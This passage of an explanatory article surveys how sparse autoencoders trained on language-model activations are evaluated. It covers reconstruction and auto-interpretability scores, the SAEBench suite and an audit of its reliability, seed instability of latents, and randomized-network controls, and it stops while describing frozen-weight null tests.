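# How to evaluate sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, interpretability scores and randomized-model controls

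## What a sparse autoencoder does and how reconstruction and interpretability are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses, the vector has 2,304 entries. These numbers determine what the model does next, but individual entries are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts.

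The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept that the network itself represents in this way is a feature. In symbols,

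$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the activation, the $f_j$ are the feature directions, and nearly all of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. An SAE has to work backwards from many examples of $x$ to the directions and the coefficients, with neither given.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, the network has two steps:

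$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The encoder computes $h$, in which each entry belongs to one component of the SAE, called a latent. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. A latent with a positive value is active. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value, then adds up the results and a constant to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. There are many more latents than dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, use up to about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

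Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term adds up the latents' values, which penalizes using many of them, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Newer designs mostly change how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that it must exceed to be active. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first few latents to produce a passable reconstruction on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the earliest latents.

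Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, but researchers hope that a reconstruction that is both sparse and accurate will have to use the network's own features, so that the latents' directions line up with the $f_j$. Nobody can check this directly on a real language model, because there is no list of the features that, for example, Gemma-2-2B uses. As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the field therefore relies on proxy metrics.

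### Scoring reconstruction

The oldest proxies come straight from the training objective. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

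A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0.

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter much more to the model than others. Loss recovered deals with this by putting the reconstruction back into the model. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary text, swaps the activation at one layer for $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers carry on, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. The score is

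$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when the evaluator replaces the activation with zeros.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the SAE and 11.0 with zeros. Then the score is (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95. Zeroing a layer damages the model so badly, and makes the denominator so large, that almost any sensible reconstruction scores near 1. The same SAE still does real damage when measured by perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens the model is choosing between). If the losses are in natural-log units, as is standard, a rise of 0.4 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

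### Why good reconstruction can mislead

Researchers who introduce a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction against L0 and argue that their curve is better. Karvonen and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against relying on this comparison. An SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could hold a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, and reconstruct each one perfectly by switching on the matching latent. No SAE could do better on the plot, but this one would be a lookup table. It would have one entry for "Canada" in one sentence and another for "Canada" in the next, with nothing to show that the two are related.

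A milder version of this problem occurs in practice, and *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates it with toy data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations in which features appear together and 11 features active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 found the true features, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. They then built the correct SAE by hand from the known features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained with an L0 of 5, even though the trained SAE's latents were wrong.

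An SAE that may use only five latents has to leave out about six of the features present. If feature A usually appears with feature B, a latent for A that also contains a bit of B will reconstruct part of B without using a second latent. If the two rarely appear together, the latent picks up a bit of *negative* B instead. The paper also proves that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training that starts there will move away from it. In a smaller model with five features, cutting L0 from the true value of 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause this.

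So a plot of reconstruction against sparsity would lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE in favor of one that mixes features together, at least when L0 is too low. It is hard to know how often this happens with real models, because we know neither the true L0 of a language model nor its true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the problem affects most SAEs in use, but their evidence is indirect. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, small groups of latents detected labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

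### A test with known features

SAEs can have problems even when L0 is chosen well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic test in which the SAEs' settings matched the data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. Then they trained four kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. For each true feature, they found the latent with the closest direction and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the directions coincide.

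In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of roughly 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the data contained enough information to recover them and that the other three designs reconstructed the data in some different way.

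The other version was closer to real language, where some concepts are very common and most are rare. The most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature appearances, so an SAE can reduce squared error substantially while missing nearly all the other features.

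The main limitation is that the features fired independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would only make the task harder. That is plausible given the results on mixing above, but it doesn't show which SAE designs would perform best on correlated features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), another synthetic benchmark, uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them (a "golden retriever" feature can be active only if "dog" is). It found the same disconnect between reconstruction and feature recovery, in a sharper form. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the highest explained variance of the five designs but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but recovered features best. Even so, when treated as a detector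 for its matching feature, the average Matryoshka latent peaked at an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the correct labels.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this data, and a different design did best. At an L0 of 20, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.90) and average similarity (0.64), and Matryoshka had the lowest (0.77 and 0.31). The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so it would be rash to call any design the best. In this run, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, so reconstruction may well carry some information when the SAEs are otherwise similar. But it doesn't measure how many features an SAE has found, since Matryoshka reached an explained variance of 0.77 with latents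 that barely resembled the true features.

### Scoring interpretability with a language model

If the aim is latents that people can understand, one could ask people. With tens of thousands of latents per SAE that is impractical, so researchers hand the job to a language model. The result is the auto-interpretability score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline:

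1. Run the SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent is active.
2. For one latent, show a language model some of the passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked. They used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Have the model write a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "verbs indicating a return or reversal".
4. Give the description, and nothing else about the latent, to a second model, along with passages that the first model did not see. The second model predicts where the latent is active.
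5. Compare the predictions with the truth.

The choice of passages in step 2 affects the outcome. Descriptions written from only the strongest activations tend to be crisp but too narrow, and they don't fit the weaker activations that make up most of a latent's activity. Descriptions written from the full range of activations cover more but can be too vague.

Step 4 comes in several versions. In simulation, the original method, the second model predicts how strongly the latent responds at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In detection, the model receives a whole passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, which lies between the two, the model receives a passage with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A description that names the right words but the wrong setting can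 do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection. Simulation needs at least five times as many tokens as the other two.

Paulo and colleagues had human raters grade 81 descriptions and found that these scores agreed fairly well with the human grades, though the sample was small. The rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But fuzzing was much less consistent than detection when descriptions were reworded. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning and checked whether each latent kept its score. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, detection got 0.82 and 0.93 on the two language models they tested, while fuzzing got 0.24 and 0.27.

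They also found that on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the SAE's architecture accounted for less than 7%. This complicates comparisons between SAE designs. Averages over many latents were reasonably stable across random draws, but rankings of individual latents were not. Under simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict, or less.

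Even a stable interpretability score would show only that a description predicts when a latent is active, not that the latent represents something the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights often score about as well as those fitted to trained transformers.

### The chance floor

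There is a simpler trap in reading these numbers, which is that zero is not the bottom of the scale. SAEBench uses a form of detection. For each latent, the judging model sees 14 passages: ten picked at random, two with the latent's highest activations, and two more sampled in proportion to activation strength. The score is the share of correct answers. Most latents are silent on most text, so the ten random passages will usually not activate the latent. A judge that ignores the description and always answers "no" then gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of about 0.71. (If a random passage does happen to activate the latent, the floor drops a little.)

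Chanin measured 0.839 on this test for a standard SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. That is a little over two mistakes per 14 passages, compared with four for always answering "no". The SAE's score is therefore only about 44% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that do not, so a judge that always says "no" scores 0.50. The score difference between this setup and SAEBench's varies, so subtracting a constant cannot correct for it. For example, if a description lets the judge catch half of the activating passages with no false alarms, it scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86, on SAEBench's mix and 0.75 on the even mix. The 0.90 that Korznikov and colleagues report for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE therefore cannot be ranked against Chanin's 0.839. Publishing the catch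 rate and the false-alarm rate separately would remove this particular obstacle, since neither depends on the mix of passages.

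## SAEBench: eight measurements and how reliable they are

Before 2025, each alternative to plotting reconstruction against sparsity covered only one aspect of an SAE's quality. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to run the same tests on many SAEs. They trained more than 200 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, in seven designs. Five were introduced above (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). The other two are Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-anneal SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with target L0s from 20 to 640. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the design rather than the data.

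### The six tests that start from a known concept

Two of the eight measurements are loss recovered and the auto-interpretability score. For the other six, the evaluator picks a concept or subject in advance and checks how the SAE represents it.

In sparse probing, the evaluator takes texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a review is positive, and averages each latent's value over each text. A simple classifier then predicts the label from only the latents whose averages differ most between the two groups. SAEBench runs 35 such tasks with one, two and five latents, and its main results use one. On Gemma-2-2B, a classifier that reads a single raw entry of the activation gets about 65% right, and all the SAEs do significantly better.

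Feature absorption is a specific way for a latent to go wrong. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, activating both is redundant. Training can fold the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leave the first latent silent on that word. The SAE becomes sparser, but the "starts with S" latent now has holes in it. It might respond to 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. To measure this, the evaluator trains a classifier for each first letter with the correct labels and treats its direction as the true one. The absorption score is

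$$\text{absorption} = \frac{c_{\text{other}}}{c_{\text{other}} + c_{\text{main}}}$$

where $c_{\text{main}}$ is what the letter's main latents contribute along that direction and $c_{\text{other}}$ is what other latents contribute in their place. The whole test uses first letters only.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing the latents can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, an evaluator might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. They run "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, learn which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and put the edited reconstruction back into the model. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

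The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The evaluator finds latents that are often active on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on biology questions, provided it still correctly answers over 99% of the questions it previously got right in unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

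Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The evaluator trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

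Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are set to zero, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the SCR score is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The evaluator trains one classifier per profession and zeroes the latents that matter most for "dentist". The evaluator then subtracts the other classifiers' average drop in accuracy from the dentist classifier's drop. The difference is large if the SAE keeps the professions in separate latents. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the evaluator zeroes. Karvonen and colleagues zero the 20 most relevant latents ("top-20") for their main results.

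### Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of eight

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although they reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK. The margin was around 30–40% on SCR and absorption, but so small on sparse probing that Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka only "near best" in their release announcement. They also found it hard to tell apart the designs meant mainly to improve reconstruction, which is discouraging for a lot of earlier work.

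SAEBench also found that as SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss-recovered and auto-interpretability scores generally improved for every design. But absorption got worse, and SCR fell for most designs. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits a broad concept into many narrow latents, so that no small group of them contains the whole concept. A Matryoshka SAE has to keep some general latents, because its first few must reconstruct the input on their own.

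Larger SAEs may also score worse because zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a large SAE than of a small one. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500, most designs still got worse with size, though ReLU, which had the lowest scores, improved. They also trained every size on the same number of tokens, so the largest SAEs may have needed more training.

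Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge substantial limitations. Baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high rank on SAEBench shows only that an SAE is better than other SAEs. The labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. SAEs scored best on TPP and RAVEL with an L0 above 400, well outside the range that people normally use, and no single L0 was best for every measurement. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight scores into one.

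One result also reversed between versions. In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs, but after the team improved its training recipe, they had the most. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to many latents in the first batch never activating. Comparisons between designs therefore partly reflect how well the SAEs were trained.

### Testing the tests

In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench and its absorption test, published an audit of the suite. The audit uses three kinds of test and covers sparse probing, auto-interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It also covers sae-probes, a later variant of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five and more careful selection of classifier settings.

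In the first test, Chanin measured noise by running each evaluation five times on the same public SAE. Only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, changed between runs, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation itself.

For the second, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality was known, and used the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation in stages:

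1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some of the numbers tending to rise and fall together. A feature becomes active if its number passes a threshold, and rare features have high thresholds.
2. Switch off any feature whose parent in the hierarchy is inactive, and keep at most one of several siblings, since the same animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. Give each remaining feature a random strength and add up the directions. About 34 features are active on average.

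Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on this data. To measure each SAE's true quality, Chanin paired latents with features one to one and averaged their cosine similarities. Chanin then built imitations of sparse probing, SCR and TPP that used known features in place of professions and genders, and checked whether these tests ranked the SAEs in order of true quality. A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches exactly, and −1 means it is reversed.

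The third test tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion tokens of training, assuming that a good metric should rise as an SAE trains. In Chanin's main results below, "reliable difference" is the gap two SAEs must show, with one run each, before we can safely call one better.

| Test | Score on the public SAE | Reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
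| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested separately | rises |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.48 to +0.70 | rises |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | rises |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | rises |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | falls for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls for all 4 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | rises |
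| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | falls for all 4 |

TPP is the noisiest measurement. At top-50, the standard deviation between seeds was 23% of the score, and at top-20, the setting behind SAEBench's main results, it was 36%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast with sparse probing, because TPP scores start near 0 and probing accuracies start near 0.5. Still, the noise affects comparisons between SAEs. On TPP top-50, the public SAE with 65,000 latents averaged 0.094 and the one with 16,000 latents averaged 0.138. That gap of 0.044 is only about half of what two single runs would need to show a real difference.

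SCR is more repeatable, but it is unclear what a high score means. At the top-10 setting, which Chanin treats as standard, it ranked the trained SAEs in roughly the right order. However, when Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features, SCR placed it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so zeroing ten removes at least eight unrelated ones. That would also fit the results when more latents were zeroed. The correlation between SCR score and SAE quality was negative by top-50 (−0.31), and at top-500 better SAEs generally got lower scores.

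Sparse probing tracked true quality best in the tests against known features. The correlation was above 0.8 with 16 latents and tasks that combined several features. On single features, however, scores saturated: almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On the real model, sae-probes was the least noisy form of probing and distinguished between SAEs better than any other audited test.

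The evidence from training is harder to interpret. Chanin regards a falling score as a sign that the test measures something other than quality, which is reasonable for an SAE that starts from random weights. But *Sparse but Wrong* showed that training can also move an SAE *away* from the correct features when L0 is too low, so a decline in SCR late in training could in principle reflect a real loss of separation between concepts. The synthetic results are the stronger reason to distrust SCR, and the noise and near-zero correlation at top-10 are the stronger reasons to distrust TPP.

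Chanin also ran a comparison closer to everyday research, using four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the four variants: four measures from the basic reconstruction group, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL. Some of the other scores may have failed because the variants really were about equally good. Still, different tests ranked the four almost independently (the average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs). Someone who ran the suite once on a small modification would probably find a test on which it scored best.

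The audit shows that RAVEL and auto-interpretability are repeatable, but not that they track quality, because neither can be run on synthetic activations, which have no text or language model behind them. The training experiments used one language model, and the four varied SAEs had one seed each. The synthetic data assumes that every feature is a straight direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, or how much correlation, would make it realistic. When Chanin changed how often features appear or how much their strengths vary, the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each of those extra checks used only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are rough, but SCR is hard to rely on when its validity might depend that much on the data.

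### What is left of the Matryoshka result

Two of the five wins, SCR and TPP, came from the tests that Chanin recommends abandoning, but it would be too quick to dismiss both in the same way. SCR's correlation of −0.64 is for top-500, while SAEBench's main results use top-20, where the correlation was still positive. Karvonen and colleagues had themselves reported that the ranking of designs was stable from top-5 to top-50 but not at top-500. Matryoshka SAEs do score higher on SCR, since their lead of 30–40% is far larger than the seed noise of about 3% at top-20, but it is now uncertain whether that makes them better. For TPP at top-20, even the size of the lead is suspect, although the SAEBench team did compare designs at several levels of sparsity instead of relying on one pair of SAEs.

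The win on sparse probing is on a sounder test, but it was a near-tie. With a single latent, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before you can tell them apart from one run each. RAVEL scores are very repeatable. Chanin did not audit absorption, considering it a diagnosis of one particular fault rather than a measure of overall quality. The large margin on absorption is good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce that fault, at least for first letters.

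Matryoshka SAEs have some support from outside SAEBench. They led in feature recovery on the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the lead held when they varied the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy. This result does not depend on SCR or TPP. But Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchical features, and the lead disappeared in the run by Korznikov and colleagues. The case for Matryoshka now depends mainly on RAVEL and absorption, both measured on one small model. That evidence is enough to make it a sensible design to try, but it is much weaker than "five of eight" suggests.

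### Similar scores, different latents

All of these tests score an SAE as a whole, but researchers often want to make claims about individual latents, such as that a model has a feature for legal citations. For such claims, it matters whether a second SAE would contain the same latent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds often learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed for the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity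 of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

The unshared latents had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but some were very easy to describe. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, yet its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent with a high interpretability score therefore won't necessarily appear in another training run.

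Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs can have similar SAEBench scores but different latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often came close to the 500-million-token scores on reconstruction and sparse probing, while several other scores rose or fell with no clear trend. One ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.703 on auto-interpretability and 0.657 on RAVEL, compared with 0.712 and 0.641 after 500 million.

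The latents changed much more with additional training data than the SAEBench scores did. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict matching rule and found that only 2% of latents at 5 million tokens had a match in the full-data SAE. This rose to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Two full-length runs with different seeds would not match completely either, so 100% is the wrong baseline, but the upward trend is clear. For 67% of the latents at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner in the full-data SAE, but most of these pairs were not close enough in direction to count as the same latent.

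Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs across many seeds, models and designs. They found that the latents that recur from run to run carry most of what matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable latents have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they tend to occupy the same few dimensions in every run, and each SAE divides that space into latents differently. This helps explain why scores for a whole SAE can stay steady while its latents change. Before announcing that a model has a particular feature, researchers can take the easy precaution of training a second SAE and looking for the feature there.

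## Controls with random networks and random autoencoders

Retraining an SAE with a new seed shows whether a latent recurs, but a latent could recur in every run because of patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. A null test checks for this kind of problem by removing the property that a score is supposed to reflect and repeating the evaluation. If most of the score remains, a high score is poor evidence for that property.

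SAE researchers have used two kinds of randomized control. The first randomizes the language model's weights, which removes whatever the model learned from text and so tests whether a score depends on that learning. The second randomizes part of the SAE but leaves the language model intact, which tests whether a score depends on the SAE's own training. If the randomized and fully trained versions score the same in either control, this shows only that the score doesn't distinguish them, and their latents may still be very different.

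### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output);
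- the model as it was at initialization, before any training;
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's input embedding with fresh random noise, so that the same word gets a different vector every time it appears.

The noise control shows how low the scores go when there is nothing consistent to find. Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions, and scored these mainly by fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked.

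Heap and colleagues found that, in many settings across model sizes and layers, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, and both scored well above the noise control. Explained variance showed a broadly similar pattern. Loss recovered can't be compared this way because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

The result was the same when the SAEs were trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when their width and sparsity were changed moderately. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also tried tiny SAEs with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active per token. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores stayed close to those of the full-sized SAEs. So the average score was insensitive to this change in the SAE as well as to the network's training.

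### Where the structure comes from

A random network could have describable latents for two reasons. The input text may already have sparse structure, which random layers preserve, or random layers may create sparse structure of their own.

The case for preservation starts with simple algebra. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

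$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients $z$ are the same. An SAE could therefore find a latent for each original direction, even though the layer has learned nothing.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a toy model with one. They generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, passed it through a small random network with a ReLU, and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. As expected, SAEs could represent the sparse inputs with much less activity than the noise inputs. This difference nearly vanished after the random network, because its outputs looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Real word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network, but the effect was smaller. Heap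 and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which one matters more in a full transformer.

### The single-token objection

One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that the scores are similar because SAEs on random networks mostly find latents for single tokens. Such latents can score well because "activates on this token" is about the easiest description to write and to check.

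The examples that Heap and colleagues published fit this account. Each of the nine latents shown for random networks responds to a single token in its strongest examples, such as "trainers", "small" or "Stark". The descriptions are often much worse than they could be. For example, Llama described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. With better descriptions, the random networks might well have scored higher.

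Heap and colleagues had suspected something similar and measured it with token entropy. For each latent, they took the passages that activate it most strongly and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

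In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. A latent can have high entropy without being abstract, since one for eight unrelated tokens has the same entropy as one for eight words about money. Latents from the noise control had consistently high entropy. In the 6.9-billion-parameter comparison, the trained model stood out for a group of latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. These latents responded to many different tokens, and a description could still predict when they would respond. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

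This agrees with an earlier control in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained an SAE on a copy of a one-layer transformer with the entries of every weight matrix shuffled. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for them. The team concluded that training had given the model richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce. Heap and colleagues found much the same kind of latent. Their averages seem to contradict this conclusion because an average score doesn't measure what the latents are about, which Bricken and colleagues examined.

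Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random networks in their 2024 work on chess and Othello models. Board games offer a stricter test because the positions of the pieces provide a list of concepts to look for. Whether there is a knight on F3 depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that detects the latest move's token is not much help in determining it. A random network is likely to do badly on any test whose concepts can't be identified from the current token alone.

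Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's effect on the model's output can also separate the two cases. An SAE's training data contains nothing about how later parts of the model use the activations. If a latent responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, correlations in the text can't explain its effect on the output. A random network doesn't make sensible predictions that a latent could influence.

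### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment found good reconstruction with poor feature recovery, also ran null tests on real models. They kept the language model as it was and restricted the SAE's training in three ways:

1. **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's decoder direction is random and never changes. The encoder trains normally.
2. **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
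3. **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

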